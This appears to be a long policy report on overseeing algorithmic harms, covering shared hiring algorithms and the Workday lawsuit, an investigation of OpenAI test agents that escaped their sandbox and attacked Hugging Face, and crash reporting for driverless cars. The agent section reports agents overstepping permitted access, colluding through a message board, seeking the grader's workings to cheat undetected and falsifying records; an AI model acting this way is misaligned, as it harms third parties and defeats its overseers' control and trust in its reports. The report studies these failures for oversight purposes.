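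When pymetrics ran 939 sampled applicants through 495 of its models, even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52 of them. But people apply to only a few jobs, so they could still be rejected by all of them. To bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, an applicant would have had to try 25 models, compared with ten if the models' decisions had been independent.

### Does sharing do any harm overall?

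Hedden and Raghavan's main objection is that a shared algorithm does not reduce the number of jobs. If ten employers have ten vacancies, they will hire ten people whichever tool they use. A suitable person who fails everywhere loses a job that somebody else gets. The 20% in the example above therefore measures who loses out, not extra unemployment.

The remaining worry is that the same people lose every time. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a decent algorithm would respond to new skills and recent work, so its rankings would change from year to year. The pymetrics system left less room for such changes, at least during the 330 days for which it reused old results.

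Sharing a model can even help some applicants. If all firms rank people the same way, those at the top get offers from every firm and can pick their favourite. In Kim and colleagues' simulated job market, people who found work got jobs they liked better when all firms used one model. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of applying widely, which takes time and money. Sending 30 applications instead of one made a person about twice as likely to find a job when firms shared a model, but seven times as likely when firms chose at random. These gains go to people whom the algorithm rates well or who can apply to only a few places, and they don't make up for the harm to someone it has misjudged.

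Human recruiters' decisions are not independent either. Hedden and Raghavan cite research showing that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate people who speak with a non-native accent. An applicant with such an accent can face the same prejudice at all ten employers even without software. So no real job market reaches the ideal of one in ten million, and a shared tool should be compared with recruiters who already share some biases. A single tool is also easier to test and correct than ten hiring departments, if somebody can test it.

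Hedden and Raghavan are most persuaded by the objection that a shared system may keep choosing familiar kinds of candidate and so never gather evidence that it has underrated the others. In their simulations, separate groups that learned independently were more likely to identify the better of two options than one group that pooled its information.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using screening tools from Workday, a large supplier of personnel software, and was rejected every time. In 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, in a federal court in California. His claims rest largely on disparate impact, the legal theory that a seemingly neutral practice can be unlawful discrimination if it puts a protected group at a marked disadvantage, even without intent to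 discriminate.

The first obstacle was that Workday was not the employer for these jobs. US discrimination law covers employers and their agents, meaning those who act on an employer's behalf. In 2024 the court let Mobley argue that Workday was an agent because its customers had handed it part of the work of choosing whom to hire. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the court acted partly to avoid a loophole in liability. Without the agent theory, an employer could pass its screening to a vendor that applicants had no way to sue. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, supported Mobley's argument.

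In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other people with the same complaint can join. Workday had objected that the group would contain millions of dissimilar workers and innumerable employers (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). The judge held that Workday's scoring and ranking amounted to a unified policy and that the applicants were "alike in the central way that matters" (Mealey's, *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*, 2025). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) believed this was the first such ruling in the country about AI in hiring. Monoculture helps the applicants here, because a tool that treats everyone alike gives them a common question for a court to answer.

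Two rulings in 2026 let most of the case proceed. In March, Judge Lin held that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants from disparate impact, although two federal appeals courts have decided otherwise, HR Dive (2026) reported. In June, she allowed claims under California law, even from people who lived and applied for jobs outside the state, because the plaintiffs allege that the scoring took place at Workday's California headquarters. She also rejected Workday's argument that it could be liable only if its customer was, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. The court dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

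None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminates. In April the two sides were still gathering evidence, with no trial date reported, according to AI Law Wiki's *Mobley v Workday Inc*. A hundred rejections prove little on their own, since someone with a 2% chance at each job would fail at all 100 about 13% of the time. Employers can also switch some of Workday's features on or off, so people may have made some of the decisions. Workday denies the allegations and says its AI recruiting tools are not trained to use or even identify race, age or disability. That may be true, but the tools could still discriminate. The pymetrics games included no questions about race either, and the company tried to remove bias from its models, but Bommasani and colleagues still found racial disparities in the results.

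### What an outside body could find out

A vendor can compare results across its own customers, but it has little reason to publish them and cannot see its rivals' records. A regulator with access to several vendors' records could match each applicant's results across employers, with names removed, and count how many people were rejected everywhere they applied. To learn whether the rejections were mistakes, it could ask experienced recruiters to review a random sample of those people without seeing their scores.

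An external overseer would also have to examine individual jobs. US regulators generally look for discrimination when a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of that of the group with the highest rate. Across all pymetrics positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes this test. But when Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, 10.6% of positions failed the test for Black applicants. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black people. Official guidance for New York City's bias audit law appears to let auditors merge data from many employers, which could hide such failures.

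Bone and colleagues want regulators to run standard audits that measure how closely different firms' biases match. US agencies are far from doing this. The EEOC collects yearly reports on the make-up of large employers' workforces, but these contain only totals, which cannot be traced to individual applicants. The agency also has authority only over discrimination, so it could do little for someone whom every model rejects for playing a game too cautiously. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

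Researchers can fill part of the gap only when a vendor lets them. Bommasani and colleagues' agreement with pymetrics gave the company no veto over their findings, but they fear that publishing those findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data. They suggest that legislators consider making access compulsory.

A court can force a vendor to hand over evidence. In July 2025, after expanding the Workday case to cover a second set of AI features, HiredScore, the court gave Workday until 20 August to identify the customers using them, according to AI Standard of Care. But a lawsuit covers only the companies it names, so the Workday case cannot show whether applicants rejected by Workday's tools were also rejected by other vendors' tools. Lawsuits are also slow. Mobley first complained to the EEOC in June 2021, and five years later the court was still deciding which claims could go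 ahead.

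## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

Grok, ChatGPT and the hiring tools were already in use when people began to complain about them, but an AI system can also harm outsiders while its developer is still testing it. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts more than a million AI models for other people to use. An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a long task on a computer, choosing its own steps. Hugging Face had no part in the test and did not know about it.

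### The break-in

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could find and exploit security flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it already offered to customers, and the other was a research model it never planned to release. To see the full extent of what the models could do, OpenAI turned off some of their safeguards and ran them in a test environment that was supposed to be sealed. From 8 July, some of the agents got out and onto the internet.

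Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had tasks made impossible by flaws in the test, and they hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how the scoring worked. Of 533 agents active on the board as the attack spread, more than 90% quickly joined in. Their failures were correlated because the agents ran on the same two models and read the same messages, and the harm fell on a third party, Hugging Face.

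According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers between 11 and 13 July and took full control of at least one machine. They copied passwords and other credentials, four private code repositories and some private data, including a large file from a user's account. Fortune (2026) reported that most of their roughly 17,600 actions failed, but enough succeeded for them to break in. OpenAI (2026) said in a July update that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services.

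Hugging Face was the first to detect the intrusion, using its own monitoring. It cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the attack three days later in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). By then it had also told law enforcement. It found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform, but it had to rebuild the affected machines, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists. It did not know whose agents had attacked it. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the material looked like an attack, so the staff used a freely downloadable model instead.

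On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI staff to agents at work inside the company's own network. On 20 July, the staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and told Hugging Face. OpenAI announced the incident publicly the next day, saying that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The technical report shows that this discovery came six days after Hugging Face had ended the attack, and that it began with an alert about a different set of actions. OpenAI later said it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED.

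### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI had at least three chances to intervene before the attack. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to the same kind of test. On-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and responders found that someone or something had taken control of it. They shut it down, revoked the agents' credentials and tightened the restrictions. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents escaped again a day later.

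The internal controls therefore detected the problem repeatedly, but OpenAI failed to turn the alerts into a decision. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not recognise the importance of the agents' communication in early July, and that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. It also says the monitoring it uses on its released products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe, but it had not applied that monitoring to this research. X's risk reports had a similar gap, since they covered the platform but left out Grok.

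OpenAI probably let the test continue in June because different people saw different warnings and nobody put them together. That is a simpler explanation than the economic one, that OpenAI took too little care because the harm would fall on someone else. Stopping the test would have delayed research, and Hugging Face bore much of the harm from continuing. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI had strong selfish reasons to prevent.

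A better internal rule might have been enough, such as halting any test whose agents reached the internet without permission. An outside body could have helped before 8 July only if OpenAI had told it about the earlier events and it had understood them better than OpenAI's staff did. A week after the disclosure, Klonick (2026) argued in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that the real lesson was not that AI had gone rogue, and that self-serving hype was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. The missed alerts partly support her, because handling alerts carefully is ordinary security work. But she wrote four weeks before the public learned that hundreds of agents had divided up the work and recruited one another, behaviour that a conventional security review might not look for.

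### Six days on the premises

OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to study the agents' behaviour. METR is a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities and conduct, and Redwood Research studies ways to keep such systems safe. No authority ordered the investigation. On 29 July, OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI asked to include the last question.

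Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood did the work. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back for two more visits, making six days in all. They spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material dated from 7 July or later. This period excluded the agents' behaviour during training in May and their breach of OpenAI's own network on 19 July. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response or its plans to prevent a repeat.

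They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits for running OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but it could not stop them from describing the general scope and terms of the work. It limited the published report to thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while their private report to the company had over a hundred. The published report says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to the conclusions.

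In July, OpenAI said that its models broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could cheat without the scorer detecting it. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined anyway, partly out of a general inclination to help one another. Agents had falsified some entries in about 7% of the records that the investigators examined, although only in small experiments. Later investigators who rely on an AI system's own records will have to consider that the system may have falsified them.

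The main practical limit on the investigation was the amount of material. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording what one agent did and how it reasoned. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A million tokens is very roughly 750,000 words, which would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take one person more than thirty working years. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The investigators checked what they could, found errors that had gone unnoticed for some time, and expect that others remain. The records were also incomplete, covering a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board in the period studied.

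### The dispute over the terms

In a letter to OpenAI on 9 September, Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited a *New York Times* report that the company had dictated the terms and released data on only one week of the agents' activity. The agreed period was 18 days, though most of the data covered about a week. He also wrote that other researchers had later found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, written over several weeks by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers suggested that OpenAI knew of this by June. Investigators free to set their own scope could have looked for other places where the agents had been active and asked when the company learned of them.

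Outside investigators also need companies to invite them back, which gives them a reason to soften their criticism even if the companies don't pay them. Wijk and colleagues worried that their report might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents. They say this affected their judgement calls about drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

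The best reply is that the voluntary arrangement gave the public facts that no law required OpenAI to publish. KQED noted that California law requires public disclosure of data breaches, but that no rule in force required it for an incident like this one. OpenAI may still have had to report the incident privately to an authority. The company also gave the investigators more than it had first agreed to. They worked from about 285 transcripts on their first two visits and received another, overlapping set of 1,196 for the third. They say each return visit led them to revise and expand the report substantially.

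OpenAI published its technical report on the same day as METR and Redwood's, so the two can be roughly compared. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged that OpenAI's report mostly confirmed what people already knew and left the most important questions unanswered. He found METR and Redwood's far more revealing. Only OpenAI's report covers the missed warnings and the details of the damage, among other things, but OpenAI chose to disclose these, and METR and Redwood had agreed not to investigate them.

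When disclosure is voluntary, a company can withhold information. Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI for its logs, and OpenAI's reply of 31 August referred him to the METR and Redwood investigation, among other material. Casar called the reply insufficient because it did not release the logs. A narrow investigation can thus become a company's answer to broader questions.

### Finding the cause

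METR published a proposal for more ambitious investigations the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. METR wants AI companies to log every incident in which agents act against the intentions of the people in charge of them, and to examine the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them closely.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, each investigation should establish what happened and why. Investigators would ask which models took part, under what conditions and safeguards, how their reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. To explain why it happened, they would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs, find out whether it appeared suddenly,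 and judge whether the developer's planned remedy would address the cause.

The cause matters because a company can repair a test environment without changing the model inside it. If training taught the model to cheat when a task seems impossible, the model may also cheat in the next environment, and so may other models trained the same way. Researchers could test this explanation by training a second version of the model without the suspect material and checking whether it cheats less often. METR considers such experiments useful for the most thorough investigations and says a full investigation could take weeks or months. A narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

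The OpenAI investigation fell well short of this.

| What METR asks for | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, with some gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
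| Experiments that remove part of the training data | Outside the agreed scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on the premises, over 19 days |

The missing model powered about 90% of the agents in the set of 1,196 transcripts. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented anyone from testing how the model would behave in other situations.

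OpenAI's partial explanation, reported by Axios, is that models in training sometimes earned rewards after using methods their developers did not intend, which can reinforce the use of such methods. This is plausible, and it reflects poorly on the company. But Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to check it, so outsiders cannot yet say whether it accounts for the attack or whether OpenAI's new training measures will work.

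### An investigator that needs no invitation

Congress requires the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, to investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States, determine its probable cause and recommend ways to prevent another. The board does not need an airline's permission, and the law, published by govinfo, lets it subpoena witnesses and evidence. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The board's chair described its investigation to reporters the next day (Fortune, 2025). By contrast, METR and Redwood arrived at OpenAI 16 days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

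Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want a federal body with similar powers over serious AI incidents. In a *Guardian* article quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they wrote that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so "at OpenAI’s discretion and with its consent". The body could demand documents and testimony and bring in specialists such as METR. To protect developers, it could investigate only after clearly defined events, would have to limit each investigation to that incident, and would keep some information confidential. A single agency would take the lead so that a company did not face several investigations at once.

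An investigator with these powers could have followed the evidence back to May and forward to 19 July. It could also have asked the staff on call why they let the June test continue, and required OpenAI to keep an isolated copy of the research model for experiments.

The aviation model has limits, though. The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them, and it relies on airlines and manufacturers for much of its technical knowledge. An AI investigator would depend on developers at least as heavily, because few people outside these companies can interpret the evidence. AI incidents can also be easier to hide than plane crashes, and an investigator's powers are of little use unless someone reports the incident first. In July, Hugging Face could tell that it had been attacked but not by whom, and if the agents had done their damage only inside OpenAI, outsiders might never have heard of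 it.

Some officials can already demand evidence. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and other states asked it to preserve documents, Axios reported. Senator Josh Hawley opened his own investigation (Washington Examiner, *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face*). Arnold and Llerena reply that no government agency has both the authority and the expertise to establish the technical facts. Congress may create something closer to their proposal. A bipartisan bill would create a board to review cyber and AI matters (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

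Aviation's other advantage is its large body of past cases. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that aviation and other safety-critical fields collect reports of near misses as well as accidents, so investigators can look for patterns across many events. The Hugging Face case shows that a leading developer's internal controls can produce several warnings and still fail to prevent harm to an outsider, but not how often this happens. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests, so the 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of them, but the investigators studied only agents that had used the message board. A single case also cannot show whether OpenAI is more careless than its competitors or just more open about its failures.

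Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. In May, METR had published a report, based on information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions. But it is hard to judge risk from the number of incidents alone. Suppose one company reports ten incidents in 10 million agent runs, and another reports two in 100,000. The second company's incident rate is twenty times higher, even though it reported fewer incidents. If it also checks its logs less thoroughly, the real difference in rates could be larger.

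## Compulsory crash reports for driverless cars

An investigator can start work only after somebody reports an accident. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes of self-driving cars since June 2021, when it served its Standing General Order on 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). Older federal rules required carmakers to send NHTSA quarterly reports on deaths and injuries only where someone had alleged a defect, and the reports did not identify automated cars.

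### Which crashes companies must report

The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving under certain conditions, as in a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel. It also covers "Level 2" driver assistance systems, which steer and control speed but require the human driver to pay full attention throughout. The order names 106 manufacturers, developers and fleet operators, which must report a crash if such a system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before it. Private owners and drivers don't have to report. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* sets out the current rules, with deadlines that run from when the company learns of the crash.

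| What happened | Automated driving | Level 2 assistance |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an air bag deployment, or a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user struck | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away, with none of the above | Within 5 days | No report |
| A lesser crash with over $1,000 of damage, or with property damage where the car hit something or no other vehicle was involved | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
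| A traffic violation or near miss without a crash | No report | No report |

These rules date from an amendment that took effect in June 2025. Before then, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes and ten days to send an update. They also had to report every crash of a driverless car, however slight, and file a monthly return even when they had nothing to report. NHTSA dropped the one-day deadline because it forced companies to keep staff on call at weekends, while the agency itself often took several days to follow up. The agency also said that most companies contact it directly about a serious crash.

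In 2026 NHTSA asked the White House budget office, which must approve such requests for information, to extend the scheme for three years. Most of the 14 public comments supported the extension, though many proposed changes. NHTSA left the 2025 rules unchanged.

The agency expects 9,574 reports a year. About 5,400 would be first reports on driverless cars, 3,700 first reports on driver assistance, and the rest updates. Staff spend about 15 minutes on three-quarters of the reports and an average of two hours on the others, looking for crashes that deserve an investigation and for patterns that suggest a defect. In January 2026, for example, NHTSA learned from a report under the order that a car run by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had struck a child near a school. The agency opened an investigation on 28 January, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child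 in the area of a school* (2026).

NHTSA publishes most of this material in data files that it updates monthly. The files list the company, vehicle, month, road conditions and what the car hit, and include a short narrative. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a company can ask the agency to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative.

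### The Cruise report that left out the dragging

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven vehicle in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, which was majority-owned by General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its detection system did not register that she was underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet (6 metres).

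Cruise staff described the crash to NHTSA by video call the next morning and did not mention the dragging. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, they tried to show video of the dragging, but technical problems kept that part from playing. That afternoon Cruise filed its one-day report, which again left out the dragging, although the form required an account of events before, during and after the crash. Cruise gave NHTSA a copy of the video the same day, but its ten-day report did not correct the omission.

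NHTSA discovered what was missing when it watched the video it had requested. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it concluded that the company had misrepresented safety information. In November Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change how the software responded after a collision. About a year after the crash, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, and then a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if the company met its obligations for three years.

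The report on its own would have misled the regulator. NHTSA caught the omission because it could demand the evidence behind the report, and somebody there looked at it. Someone with only the public data file could not have caught it. The episode also weakens one of NHTSA's reasons for relaxing the deadline in 2025. Cruise did contact the agency promptly, but its spoken account left out the same information as its written one.

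Two million dollars is a modest sum for a company owned by General Motors. The permit suspension probably hurt Cruise more, and much sooner, because the company could not run driverless cars in California without the permit. But the state had suspended it, and NHTSA had no permit of its own to suspend.

NHTSA also made Cruise report much more than the Standing General Order requires. For at least two years, the company had to report how many cars it was running, the miles they drove, the software updates likely to affect their driving, and any traffic citations or violations it observed. The other companies covered by the order did not have to report these things. Two years after the Cruise crash, NHTSA lacked a report on traffic violations from Waymo.

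### Why no crash report mentioned the school buses

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta approached a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its far side, passing close to children getting off. It hit nobody, so the order did not require a report. NHTSA learned of the incident from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. The agency's file, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), listed one incident and no crashes. But because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency reasoned that similar incidents had very likely happened already.

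In 2024, the Austin Independent School District in Texas put cameras on all 519 of its buses to catch drivers who passed them illegally. By 20 November 2025, its lawyers had counted 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. The district's letter to the company, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), described a car that drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

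Waymo's internal controls had also found the problem. According to the recall notice it later filed, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its monitoring picked up a car that slowed for a bus on 22 September and then drove on too early. In October its engineers looked into a rise in such events and traced the fault to two parts of the software that had been safe enough separately. One was an existing feature meant to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The other was a new way of predicting what other road users would do, introduced in a release dated 20 August that reached most of the fleet in mid-September. With both in place, a car waiting at a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on to clear the path. OpenAI's sycophantic update also combined changes that had each looked harmless.

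A news report, bus cameras and the company's own monitoring all picked up the fault. The compulsory scheme missed it because it only covers crashes. A duty to report citations would have helped, though perhaps by less than one might expect. Waymo received its first citation for this behaviour on 25 September. Under the order's monthly schedule, it would have had to report the citation to NHTSA by 15 October, two days before the agency opened its investigation. With a five-day deadline, the report would have been due 17 days before the investigation. The greater benefit would have been that NHTSA had citations from every city where Waymo operates, instead of starting with a single incident in Atlanta. Rules that cover near misses also create extra work, and the newer reporting laws for frontier AI developers likewise have to settle which incidents must be reported.

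### One correction for 3,067 cars

On 30 October, a Waymo safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release. The company installed it on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 24 November, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether Waymo planned to file a recall for the fix. Waymo's Safety Board decided to file one eight days later, and the company filed the notice on 10 December.

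In US law, a recall is a formal statement that a vehicle or its equipment has a safety defect, together with a remedy, which can be new software. In this case, no car went back to a workshop. Every car had the correction by the time Waymo filed, and Waymo had no customers to notify because it owned all the cars. The recall still obliged Waymo to put the cause, the dates and the number of cars on the public record, and to commit itself to a remedy that NHTSA could later examine.

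Risk compounds in such a fleet because the cars share software, but that also makes a fault much easier to find for anyone who can see all the records. When NHTSA opened its investigation, it put the fleet at 2,000 cars, which works out to about 1,000 miles a week for each. Suppose a software fault occurs once in every million miles. A single car would show it about once in 19 years, and its owner would probably call it a freak event. The whole fleet would show it twice a week.

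A software fault is also quicker to correct than the habits of human drivers. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that before Austin installed its cameras, drivers passed school buses illegally 10,000 to 12,000 times a year. Cameras and citations, which correct one driver at a time, have reduced that to a little over 7,000. Waymo changed the software in its entire fleet in twelve days, though an earlier update had also spread the fault to the entire fleet.

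### Why the violations continued

Waymo told the school district on 5 November that software updates were in place. The district counted five more violations in the following two weeks. Waymo was still installing the updates until 17 November, so some of the cars may not have had them yet, and these violations do not prove that the updates failed. Incomplete installation cannot explain the later violations. The district reported another on 1 December, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Probing Reports of Waymos Illegally Passing School Buses 19 Times* (2025), and its total had reached 24 by mid-January.

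At least one of the later violations appears to have had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up students and sent a remote worker in Michigan a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. These details come from the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), and the board has not yet determined a probable cause. If the account is correct, the software was right to stop the car and a person overruled it, so changing the feature about blocking buses would not have prevented the violation.

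In early December the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses for four hours of trials with two cars, but two or three more violations followed. A trial this small can easily miss an occasional fault. If a car makes an error at one bus in 100, a test of 50 encounters will show no error about 60% of the time. Waymo would need about 300 encounters to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

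The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it could guarantee they would obey the law. Waymo refused. Yet in 2026, when its cars had trouble with construction zones, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it understood the cause. NHTSA records show that it decided on a recall on 8 June, began updating the software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June. A mistake on a freeway endangers Waymo's paying passengers as well as everyone else, whereas the school bus fault mainly endangered children outside the car. This contrast is what we would expect from the externality argument. But it is only one pair of decisions, and Waymo may have thought the freeway fault more dangerous, or learned from the criticism over the buses.

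In November 2026, almost a year after the recall, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the correction was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It could then demand a new or wider recall, but the query is not a finding that the first one failed. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). If so, the citations had stopped about eight months before NHTSA opened the query, although schools were on holiday for part of that time.

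Waymo has continued to recall its whole fleet. A May 2026 recall over flooded roads covered 3,791 vehicles. On 30 November, the company announced two more, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). June's recall concerned a problem similar to the closed lanes, so its fix may not have covered every case. A rising number of recalls could mean that the cars are getting worse, that a growing fleet is meeting more unusual situations, or that Waymo and NHTSA are quicker to call a fault a defect.

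### Counting crashes without counting miles

The crash reports have the same ambiguity as METR's tally of 44 incidents with AI agents. NHTSA warns that its totals cannot be compared because companies do not have to report how many cars they run or how far the cars travel.

Comparing Waymo's violations in Austin with those of other drivers requires knowing its share of the traffic that met stopped school buses. Waymo's 24 violations came in roughly the first half of the school year, when all drivers together would have committed about 3,500, so Waymo's share of violations was about 0.7%. If its cars made up 2% of that traffic, they broke the law about a third as often as the average vehicle, but if they made up 0.2%, the rate was more than three times the average. The bus cameras cannot provide the traffic share, because they record the vehicles that pass illegally but not all those that wait.

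NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter dated 3 December 2025, required Waymo to state how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus. NHTSA asked twelve sets of questions and demanded video of every incident, including those that the Standing General Order did not cover. If it failed to answer, Waymo faced penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, to a maximum of about $139 million. METR and Redwood, by contrast, had to agree their seven questions with OpenAI before they could begin. A regulator with these powers can collect such exposure data after it suspects a problem, but it would need to collect them routinely to notice that one company's rate was unusually high.

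Companies also differ in how much they know about their own crashes. A robotaxi operator has cameras and sensors on every car and usually learns of a crash at once. The maker of a privately owned car with Level 2 assistance may hear nothing unless the owner complains. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* gives the example of Ford, which learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks later, and of another in Philadelphia a month later, when federal investigators called. Ford was collecting data from its cars for its own purposes but had not set up the system to detect crashes. Because the duty to report begins when a company receives notice, a company that monitors its cars carefully files more reports and looks more dangerous. Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products, wants the duty to cover any crash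 a company has the technical means to detect. NHTSA received comments on its definition of notice in 2026 and did not change it.

These are serious objections to ranking companies by the published totals, but they matter less for NHTSA's purpose, which is to find defects. In January 2026, one report of an injured child was enough for the agency to start an investigation, regardless of how far Waymo's cars had driven. Reporting fleet size and mileage would also be easy, since operators already know both figures. NHTSA required them from Cruise.

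### Cost, secrecy and the comparison with human drivers

NHTSA estimates that companies spend 19,208 hours a year on the scheme, at a cost of about $2.4 million, and that its own first review of the reports costs about $700,000. The cost to companies works out to about $250 a report, or $22,000 a year for the average company, though a large robotaxi operator will pay far more. These estimates leave out the much heavier work of answering an investigation. The sums are still small for the car industry, and the 2025 amendment cut the estimated hours by more than a third. Cost was a better argument against the old one-day deadline and duplicate reports than it is against compulsory reporting itself.

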